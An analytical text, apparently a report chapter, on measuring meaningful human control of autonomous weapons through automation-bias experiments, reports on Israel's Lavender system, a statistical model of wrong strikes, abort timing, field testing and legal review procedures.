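The two basic measures are the share of wrong nominations that the operator catches and the share of correct ones that the operator refuses. Suppose a weapon nominates 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. An operator who catches 60% of the errors stops 12 and lets 8 through. If the operator also refuses 5% of the 980 correct nominations, that adds 49 mistaken refusals.

| | Operator refuses | Operator approves | Total |
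|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Nomination is correct | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure here. This operator makes the right decision 943 times out of 1,000, while someone who approves everything without looking is right 980 times. But the operator catches 60% of the errors and the other person catches none, so the share of errors caught shows who is exercising control.

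The table also suggests why operators may stop refusing. Of this operator's 61 refusals, 49 are mistakes, and a commander who sees mainly the targets lost this way may press the crew to trust the machine. The number of wrong strikes depends on the machine's error rate as well as the operator's. If 200 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, the same operator would let 80 of them through.

Researchers should record decision times separately for correct and wrong nominations. If operators spend no longer on the wrong ones, they may not have noticed anything odd. However, an expert may recognise a familiar error at once, so a quick decision is not necessarily careless.

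Operators also need to understand the system's limits. A tester can show them cases, including some the machine is known to get wrong, and ask them to predict its response and say how sure they are. Operators who say they are 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. The exercise measures the functional understanding that Bode and Watts require, and it can reveal an operator who has passed every drill only because the drills contained familiar errors.

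A short test is weak evidence of a low error rate, even if the operator makes no errors. If an operator's true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of making no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free record. An operator who makes no errors in 60 trials may still have a true error rate of about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free trials.

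In a test of whether operators catch wrong nominations, only trials with a planted error count towards the sample size. If 2% of nominations are wrong, an operator has to see about 3,000 of them to face 60 errors, which takes nearly 17 hours at 20 seconds each. Researchers can shorten the test by planting a higher proportion of errors, but operators may then become more suspicious than they would be in service. Showing three errors to each of 20 operators would also produce 60 trials, but the pooled results would give only a rough average for the group and almost no information about its weakest member.

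### From paper missiles to nine countries

Soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Cummings and Guerlain reported an early experiment on a targeting aid in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and the designers had to decide how much to help the controller choose one for a new target.

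The participants were 64 undergraduates who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz on the display. Six others failed the quiz and were excluded. The participants worked from a printed sketch of the display. One version showed only data about the missiles, and the other also highlighted suggested choices. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the aid could cause automation bias. The designers kept automation of this decision to a minimum. Cummings and Guerlain argued that when a computer goes straight to an answer, the controller can skip the steps that would have provided the knowledge to check it. A controller may also have information that the program lacks, such as an intelligence warning that another target is about to appear.

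Horowitz and Kahn ran a far larger experiment in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. For most pictures, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The advice came with a statement either that its source had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

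Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

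The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. Half the advice was correct, so many of the changes were improvements. The downturn also depends on an end of the scale with few participants, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. And the task may have been too hard, because participants who were guessing would not lose accuracy by taking advice. Even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than they would have by guessing.

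### What later experiments found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for civilians. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as background in AI and practice scores.

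Training may explain the cadets' result, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison cannot prove it. All the civilians took the test in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become familiar, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the date from that of being a cadet. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians.

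Cadets changed their answers more often when they were told that the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) than when they were told it was still being tested (4.6%), whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The result shows that cadets take account of what they are told about testing, which is useful only if the information is true.

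Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials they counted, but this probably overstates algorithm aversion. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. By the same reasoning, some of the wrong advice merely agreed with a participant's own mistake, so the 8.3% and 18.2% must understate how often wrong advice overturned correct answers.

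Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. They ran a simulated drone campaign with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

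When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing at random. Making the robot look and talk more like a person had only a small effect.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were unsure of their memories and received no feedback on the robot's accuracy, and those online rated it better at the task than themselves. Most importantly, no participant could check its answer, because the marked image was gone. The West Point cadets and the civilians compared with them could still consult the guide. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast supports Bode and Watts's view that operators need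 a separate source of information to scrutinise a machine's choice of target.

A machine's explanations may not be enough to help operators recognize its mistakes. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a civilian experiment in which people with no prior experience of AI read its written explanations. They switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded them but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience of AI were more discerning, switching in 51% of cases when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. Across all types of explanation, wrong advice misled 32% of those with experience and 40% of those without.

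TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the armed forces, used medical triage to study human control in teams of people and machines (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, 2021). Health professionals and a software agent had to allocate scarce hospital places during a simulated epidemic, under three arrangements that gave the agent different amounts of autonomy. The researchers drew on a NATO research group's definition of meaningful human control, which requires people to make informed choices in time to influence the system. They proposed measuring whether people feel in control, whether the team follows the applicable rules, and whether its behaviour matches the person's moral values.

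The professionals felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. If weapon crews react the same way, a soldier who activates a weapon hours before it strikes may feel less responsible than one who watches the impact, and an explanation that takes time to read may help only investigators. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* says the organisation also has a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control.

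### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

Reports from Gaza about a system called Lavender describe how human approval of strikes may work in a real war. Israeli officers used this software, which marked people as suspected militants. People authorised the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. According to Common Dreams, a related system, the Gospel, marked buildings.

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the account in April 2024, based on unnamed intelligence sources. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), says that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, only to check that the person was male, and often acted as a "rubber stamp". The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, adds that the sources put the software's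 accuracy at 90% and said that its list had at one point contained as many as 37,000 people. If that accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

On this account, the approvals were nominal, mainly because the officers checked only that the target was male. That check can reveal a woman the software marked by mistake, but it catches none of the men it wrongly marked. Spending two minutes on the same check would not have helped. On the coding sheet for human control, "approval or veto" would be "nominal" even though a person approved every strike.

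The evidence is disputed. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, but its statement doesn't show whether analysts followed that rule. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the first accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Both accounts may be partly true, since commanders could have set a low threshold while some officers also checked hastily. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would make careful checking more important.

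If the checks were as brief as the sources say, automation bias may not be the only reason. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that pressure to produce targets and analysts' fatigue probably contributed. Training may reduce automation bias, but it won't help an officer whose superiors demand a certain number of approvals a day. The army's logs could help separate these causes by showing how long officers kept each file open, which intelligence they viewed, and whether they refused more targets when they had fewer to review.

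### Students, simulators and combat

A common objection to these experiments is that students in a quiet room tell us little about soldiers in combat. Holbrook and colleagues largely agree. They say their task did not resemble military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they want future studies to use people with relevant expertise. Even the West Point cadets were volunteers who took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. Many other samples are small. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, for example, tested 24 drivers and presents its results only as preliminary evidence that its method works.

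The objection is strongest against percentages such as Holbrook and colleagues' 67%, which can't be taken as the rate at which drone crews defer to software. Real crews have more training and can consult each other, which should help them catch errors. But they also face fatigue, fear and long watches in which nothing happens, and they use machines that are right far more than half the time. We don't know the net effect, and it probably differs between a frigate and an infantry unit.

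Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to combat. If the same people catch more errors when they have a second source of information, that is a good reason to give crews one, even if the size of the benefit changes in combat. We also learn more from trained crews' failures than from their successes. A crew that misses an obvious planted error when rested and safe is unlikely to catch it under fire, but catching it in a simulator doesn't mean a crew will catch it in battle.

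Better evidence has to come largely from the armed forces. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software in defence, calls meaningful human control "not yet a validated interface". It recommends that defence agencies test override and abort mechanisms with real operators in representative missions by 2030, and notes that only those agencies have access to the operators. They could do much of this during normal simulator training by planting occasional errors without telling the crew when to expect them. If one track in fifty were false, a crew that saw 3,000 tracks over a year of training would face 60 errors, which would still be rare enough to surprise them.

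## Measuring the limits placed on a weapon's operation

Operators can refuse only the strikes they have time to examine. Control over the others depends on limits that people set before they activate the weapon, such as the area it can strike, how long it can operate or how many shots it can fire. Most of these limits are quantities, so researchers can measure them more easily than a crew's attention.

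### Judging every possible strike in advance

States disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins and whether several strikes by one weapon are one attack or many. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that the law requires human judgement and that the weapon needs no human input after activation. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine.

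On this view, users have to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, and allow for any changes they could reasonably foresee. A commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers over a town for six hours has to consider every vehicle that might pass. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes there, the ICRC would call the activation an indiscriminate attack.

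A commander cannot examine hundreds of possible strikes one by one, but can rule out whole groups of them in advance. A geographic boundary excludes vehicles in the next town, a time limit excludes those that arrive tomorrow, and a narrow target profile excludes most cars. The commander can judge the remaining strikes only if they are few and similar, so the duty to assess every strike requires tight limits.

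The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator for more input. The 2012 version limited only the time, as Paul Scharre points out in an annotated copy for CNAS (2023). He also notes that testing and training once had to "ensure" this result and now only have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The directive sets no maximum area or time, and it does not apply to mines. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a White House memorandum has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so a researcher should check which version applied when a weapon was approved.

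### A model of wrong strikes

A hypothetical model shows how the limits work together. Suppose a weapon searches for armoured vehicles in an area that civilian vehicles also use. The expected number of wrong strikes is

*N* = *p*(*dA* + *rT*)

Here *p* is the chance that the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, *d* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, *A* is the area, *r* is the number of civilian vehicles that arrive per hour and *T* is the duration in hours. *dA* is the number of civilian vehicles present at activation, and *rT* is the number that arrive later.

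Let *p* be 0.02, *d* 0.2 per square kilometre, *A* 25 square kilometres, *r* 3 per hour and *T* 2 hours. The weapon encounters 5 vehicles at the start and 6 more over the 2 hours, so *N* = 0.02 × 11 = 0.22. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 1 − e<sup>−*N*</sup>, or 20%.

If a square area is made four times as large, its boundary doubles from 20 to 40 kilometres, so it is reasonable to assume that twice as many vehicles cross it each hour. The chance of at least one wrong strike then rises to 47%. The table shows some other settings.

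| Setting | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² for 2 hours | 11 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 25 km² for 1 hour | 8 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 25 km² for 2 hours, *p* halved to 0.01 | 11 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 100 km² for 2 hours | 32 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 100 km² for 6 hours | 56 | 1.12 | 67% |

A commander can also start with the highest acceptable chance of a wrong strike and use the formula to find limits on area and time. If that chance is 5%, *N* can be about 0.05, which allows between two and three civilian vehicles. The original area already contains five at activation, so no time limit would be short enough. A square with 2-kilometre sides would start with 0.8 vehicles on average and gain 1.2 an hour, so the weapon could operate for nearly an hour and a half.

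The 5% figure is invented, and humanitarian law does not set one. *N* also counts wrong targets rather than deaths, so a full bus counts as one and civilians standing beside a real tank are not counted. A commander would have to estimate that harm separately.

The model also shows why a weapon should not stay active after its targets have left. If one real tank is in the area and the weapon has a 90% chance of striking it, the original settings give an average of 0.9 correct strikes and 0.22 wrong ones. If the tank has left, every strike will be wrong.

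### When the model fails

The calculation assumes that the weapon makes one decision about each vehicle, that *p* is the same for all of them, and that an error about one vehicle doesn't make an error about the next more likely. It also assumes that the weapon has enough munitions to strike every vehicle it selects.

Errors are often related in practice. Suppose all 11 civilian vehicles are lorries of the same model in one convoy, and there is a 2% chance that the weapon's software will misclassify that model in the day's light. The expected number of wrong strikes is still 0.22, but the chance of at least one falls from 20% to 2%. If the error happens, the weapon may strike all 11. Two weapons with the same *N* can therefore carry very different risks, and a researcher should report the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

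Repeated checks raise the risk. If the weapon checks each vehicle ten times and each check carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of striking a given vehicle rises to 18%, and *N* rises from 0.22 to about 2. Ten drones that each check every vehicle once would have the same effect. Real checks of the same vehicle are partly related, so the true figure would usually lie between these values. A tester needs to know how often the software decides, and a brochure is unlikely to include that information.

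An enemy can also change the numbers on purpose. For instance, moving tanks into a busy street raises *d* around the targets. The model is more useful for comparing settings than for predicting the result of a mission.

### Target type

Users set the target type by choosing a profile and, on some weapons, how closely a reading must match it. Requiring a closer match lowers *p* but makes the weapon miss more real targets. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in its directive, which calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives.

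To measure the limit, a tester presents the weapon with objects it should ignore and calculates *p* for each kind, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If the weapon never mistakes a car for a target but mistakes 20% of lorries for one, and one vehicle in ten is a lorry, the average is only 2%.

The ICRC gives two examples of how much the choice of target matters. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A better sensor would not solve that problem if the trucks are the same model.

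A target profile can also fail without any sensor error. If an army returns a requisitioned lorry to its civilian owner an hour after activation, the weapon may identify the model correctly and still strike unlawfully. Researchers can measure how often the weapon misclassifies objects on a test range, but they also need data from elsewhere on how often an object that fits the profile is not a lawful target at that moment.

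### Area

People can limit the area where a weapon operates by programming a boundary, limiting its fuel, fixing it in place or steering it themselves. Boulanin and colleagues add that they can put places within that area, such as schools and hospitals, on a no-strike list. Because the list marks fixed places, it does not protect a school bus on the road.

Researchers should measure all the ground the weapon could strike, which may be larger than the area authorised in the order. They can plot the weapon's positions from its logs, add the distance at which it can detect and hit something, and compare the result with the authorised boundary. They should repeat the test with false satellite navigation signals, because these may cause the weapon to miscalculate its position and apply the boundary in the wrong place.

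Search areas vary widely among American weapons. According to CNAS, the sensor-fuzed CBU-105 bomb can attack vehicles in an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. CNAS adds that releasing the bomb from higher up extends this to 15 acres, but 1,500 by 500 feet is already about 17 acres, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a loitering weapon for finding mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. At the density of civilian vehicles in the model, the LOCAAS search area would contain 32 of them, while the bomb's area would have about one chance in 70 of containing any.

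The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it. CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer mission. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

The area a weapon needs to search can also grow while the weapon is travelling. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and later retired without using it in combat, searched the area that its target could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 28 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. Doubling the delay to an hour quadruples the area in which the weapon may find the wrong object.

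### Duration

Users limit how long a weapon operates with a timer, the fuel supply or a command to switch off. They may set the duration for each mission or choose one of several programmed modes. Kayser and Pletsch prefer setting it for each mission because this makes users think about the limits a mission needs. A reviewer can check mission logs for signs of whether users do so. If a crew entered the same duration on forty missions in very different places, it probably did so out of habit.

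A researcher should measure the time from the last human look at the area to the first possible strike and to the last possible strike. A weapon may search for only five minutes, but if it flies for an hour first, its users' information is already an hour old when the search begins.

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. American policy does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but a model of tank is too general to count as one. The directive does not specify how long a formation remains the same group after it breaks up. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after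 20 minutes, an area of 314 square kilometres. A commander who approved an attack on one field did not necessarily approve a search of that size.

Duration limits can fail if a timer stops, fuel lasts longer than planned, or a crew keeps reactivating the weapon. To compensate for long operating periods, Boulanin and colleagues want narrower target profiles, smaller areas of operation and stronger fail-safes.

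### Number of engagements

The simplest way to limit the number of engagements is to load fewer munitions. A loitering munition that destroys itself when it strikes can engage only once, while a gun may need software that locks it after a set number of engagements. A tester can present more valid targets than the limit allows and check whether the weapon stops at the limit.

A limit on engagements does little to prevent the first wrong strike, but it restricts how many times the weapon can repeat the error. In the case of the 11 identical lorries, a weapon with a limit of two could hit at most two before a person had to reactivate it.

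Users and testers have to agree on what counts towards a limit on strikes. A gun may fire several bursts at one object, and twenty drones with one warhead each can make twenty strikes even if each drone obeys a limit of one. The limit should therefore apply to the whole operation. The ICRC allows a commander to weigh the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one finite attack, for example on an air defence system. Otherwise, the commander must weigh each strike separately against the civilian harm it may cause.

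The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent for setting a numerical limit in law. Its ban exempts a munition only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which can detect and engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The CBU-105 contains 40 small munitions, well over that limit.

### Presence of civilians

If there are no civilian objects in the area and none arrive, *N* is zero no matter how poor the sensor is. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

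A researcher can check whether an area is really empty by counting. Drone footage, radar tracks and ships' transponder signals can be used to estimate *d* and *r*, preferably with data from the same hour and day of the week as the planned operation. Counts during the operation then show whether the estimates were right. A check made only at activation measures *d* but not *r*.

Counts from the air tend to be too low where people hide from aircraft or park under trees. If a survey missed half the vehicles in the original example, the true *N* would be 0.44, and the chance of a wrong strike would rise from 20% to 36%. Fighting also changes traffic. A warning may empty a village but fill the only road out of it, and residents may return before the weapon stops working.

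### Changes in behaviour after activation

Developers can prevent a weapon from learning during a mission by locking its software. To check the lock, a tester takes a digital fingerprint of the software and runs the same recorded sensor data through the weapon before and after the mission, then compares the results. If the outputs differ, something has changed, and the commander's assessment at activation may no longer apply.

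The ICRC considers weapons that learn after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because users cannot foresee when the weapons will apply force. At one point it extends this concern to weapons with machine learning in general. That seems too broad if the concern is that a weapon's behavior changes through learning, since a locked model always gives the same output for the same input. A locked model may still be too opaque for anyone to explain its output, but that problem needs a different test.

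A swarm may behave in ways nobody planned even if each drone follows fixed rules in locked software, because the drones respond to one another. A test of a single drone would miss this, so the trial needs as many drones as the real mission, as well as runs in which some of them fail.

### Stopping the weapon

A person's ability to abort depends on how much time they have. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 27 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres a second. It will arrive in 30 seconds. If the system needs 8 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the missile, a person has 12 seconds to abort.

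Those 12 seconds are a maximum, available only if the operator is already watching the screen and the system responds to a command at once. If the radar detects the missile at 18 kilometres, only 2 seconds remain. If two missiles arrive together and the operator judges them one after the other, that leaves 6 seconds for each.

Researchers should compare the time available for a decision with the full range of a crew's measured decision times. For example, a crew with 12 seconds to decide may seem fast enough because its typical decision takes 9, but if a quarter of its decisions take more than 12, that quarter will come too late. Detecting objects further away can give the crew more time, while a promise to supervise more closely does not.

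A tester can send abort commands at random moments to a weapon in flight and record how often they work and how long they take. The tests should include lost radio links. CNAS argues against requiring every weapon to have an in-flight abort. The CBU-105's small munitions strike within seconds of release, and supervising them individually would take 40 operators. CNAS fears that the requirement would push commanders towards less precise unguided weapons.

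The argument is strong for a weapon that strikes within seconds, because a person would learn almost nothing in that time. The point about the number of operators is less persuasive, since one person could cancel all 40 with a single command if there were time. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that searches for an hour, as the Pentagon's doubts about LOCAAS suggest. The ICRC also accepts that supervision is not always feasible, but in those cases would require the weapon to be able to destroy or disable itself.

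A 1907 convention on naval contact mines required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Testers can check a mechanism that makes an autonomous weapon harmless by letting the time limit expire, moving the weapon across its boundary or causing a fault. They should also record where the weapon comes down, because a drone that explodes over a village can harm people there.

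A backup mechanism helps only if it can work when the first one fails. Two mechanisms that each fail 5% of the time would fail together once in 400 cases if their failures were independent. If both depend on the same battery, they could fail together nearly 5% of the time. The ICRC says that having such a mechanism does not by itself fulfil a commander's duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to use that one.

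### What field tests can establish about *p*

A field test can estimate *p* for particular objects under particular conditions. Testers remove the weapon's warhead, drive civilian vehicles through its view, and count how often it selects one. As with an operator's error-free record, 150 trials without an error are still compatible with a *p* of 2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free trials.

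Uncertainty about *p* makes the model's output uncertain too. If the weapon selects 4 civilian vehicles in 200 trials, the best estimate of *p* is 2%, but values from about 0.5% to 5% are reasonably compatible with the result. With 11 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance of at least one wrong strike could be from about 5% to just over 40%. Quoting only the 20% from the original example would make the test seem far more informative than it was.

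The trials also have to be independent. Driving one van past the sensor 150 times shows very little about how the sensor responds to traffic in general. A useful sample includes different models, loads, angles, distances and weather, with extra trials for vehicles that resemble the target. Testers can then weight the results to match the traffic where commanders plan to use the weapon.

Enemies will try to deceive the weapon, so tests need opponents who do the same. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, along with analysis of unanticipated behaviour. But the opposing team in a test knows only some of the tricks that a real enemy might invent. Boulanin and colleagues point out that engineers cannot foresee a system's behaviour in every situation.

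A measured *p* needs to be compared with the error rate of people doing the same task. CNAS cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly by human operators. This figure does not give people's error rate per decision, but testers could measure that by showing crews the same vehicles through the same sensors. A lower *p* than the crews' would be a reason to use the software as an aid, but the weapon could still make more wrong strikes than a crew if it makes many more decisions.

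### New surroundings and new software

A value of *p* applies only to the place where testers measured it. The weapon that mistakes 20% of lorries and no cars has an average *p* of 2% where one vehicle in ten is a lorry, but 10% near a port where half the vehicles are lorries. With 11 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance of at least one wrong strike rises from 20% to 67%, although the weapon is the same. Snow, dust, smoke or a different camera angle could also change the 20% error rate for lorries.

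A software update also makes the old result unreliable, because it changes the system that was tested. An update that improves recognition of tanks may make the weapon more likely to select tractors. Its overall accuracy could rise while *p* gets worse for the vehicles that matter most. Testers should rerun the old trials, add new ones for whatever the update changed, and compare the results by type of vehicle.

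The Department of Defense requires tests after a weapon's software changes to check that its critical safety features still work. It also requires monitoring to find out when new surroundings call for more tests. A weapon approved in a senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Officials decide how much change is substantial, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The ICRC says states must repeat the legal review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, a requirement that would cover many small updates.

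Before a weapon is fielded, the directive also sensibly requires proof that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But every correction creates a version that the earlier trials did not cover. If developers issue an update each week and a full set of trials takes a month, crews will always be using software with an unknown *p* unless someone holds each update back until its trials are finished.

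## Tracing control through command, training and upkeep

Someone in the armed force, often an official who will never operate the weapon, decides whether to hold back a software update until it has been tested. Others decide how large an area the weapon may search, who is fit to operate it and when a crew may switch it to automatic. A researcher can find these people by following the paperwork through a single mission, which may last a few days, and then through the life of the weapon, which may last decades.

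### One mission from objective to assessment

NATO plans strikes in six phases. A commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, analysts match weapons to them, the commander approves the plan and assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and staff assess the results. The Dutch researcher Mark Roorda applied this cycle to autonomous weapons in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015). He argued that people make the main legal judgements before anyone releases a weapon, so they can keep control of a weapon that picks its own targets if they can predict what it will do.

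The table follows an invented mission in which an air force uses a munition like the Harpy to clear enemy radars from a corridor.

| Step | Who decides | On what information | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The force commander | Campaign plan, political guidance | Written orders |
| Target selection | Targeting staff propose; a board or commander approves | Intercepted signals, photographs, no-strike list | Target folder, board minutes |
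| Legal advice | A lawyer advises; the commander decides | Target folder, estimate of civilian harm | Written opinion, or just initials |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and the high command | Law, policy, expected threats | The rules, and any requests to change them |
| Weapon and mode | The commander, with weapons planners | Test results, flight time, expected jamming | Mission file with area, duration and radar type |
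| Activation | The launch crew, on an order | Latest intelligence, checklist | Launch order, console log |
| Supervision | Nobody, unless the munition has a data link | Video and status reports, if any | Screen recording, abort commands |
| Assessment | Analysts and the commander | Photographs, signals, reports from the ground | Damage assessment, after-action review |

Rules of engagement usually exist before the mission, and lawyers may advise at several steps. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff may go through every step in minutes, and the only record of the legal advice may be a line in a chat log.

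The dates on these records are as important as the signatures. Suppose a drone photographs the corridor at 06:00 on Monday, a board approves the mission that evening, and a crew launches the munition at 05:00 on Tuesday. If the munition can fly for nine hours, it could strike as late as 14:00, when the photograph is 32 hours old. Every document could be in order even though the commander's information about the area was badly out of date.

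A researcher can also follow one fact through the chain. If the photograph showed a clinic 200 metres from a radar site, the researcher can check whether the analysts put it in the folder, the lawyer saw it, the planners redrew the search area and the launch crew knew about it. If the clinic is in the folder but not in the mission file, control failed between those two steps, even if everyone signed.

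In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof used an ordinary air strike to show how little the last person in the chain may decide. An F-16 pilot attacks a military compound with guided bombs, relying on target information that others have prepared and checked. The pilot may know little independently about what is on the ground. Ekelhof concluded that the debate should consider the whole targeting process, not only the person who releases the weapon.

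That is a fair description of modern air power, but the comparison with autonomous weapons holds only in part. Somebody had examined that particular compound, whereas the planners of the Harpy mission chose a type of radar and an area, and there may be no target folder on the radar that the munition hits. The researcher should therefore look for the last step at which anyone considered the actual object, and record "none" if there wasn't one.

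Horowitz and Kahn draw a related distinction between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process, and the use of a particular weapon in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). Software that recommends targets is used in the targeting process, and people then pass the chosen targets to whoever operates the weapons. The operator may treat a target as settled, although the person who approved it may have seen little more than the software's recommendation.

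### Legal review before adoption

Long before any mission, a state should have checked that the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

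Since 1978, a Dutch committee has advised the country's defence minister on the legality of new weapons. Dutch government advisers define an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human decides to deploy it, attacks targets matching predefined criteria, and no one can stop the attack once it has begun. Under that definition, all human control has to come before launch, which makes the committee's legal review very important.

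*Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis (Schipper, 2025), examined whether Dutch procedures could cope with autonomous weapons. Schipper studied three policy documents and interviewed eleven people in operational, legal and technical roles. The thesis concludes that the Dutch army takes humanitarian law seriously, but that a thorough legal review before use may not be feasible for autonomous weapons. It also found that commanders may delegate targeting decisions to weapons that cannot reliably meet the legal requirements, and that accountability may erode in reviews after use. Eleven interviews can show where insiders expect a procedure to fail, but not how often it fails.

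The review is difficult because the same weapon may be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a town. A lawyer can approve it only with conditions, which someone must then carry into every later order. If a reviewer approved a munition for areas without civilian traffic, the researcher should look for that restriction in the training manual, the planning software and the mission file. Frequent updates add to the difficulty. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, begin their discussion of weapons reviews with the "now-familiar point" that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces can.

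### Directive 3000.09

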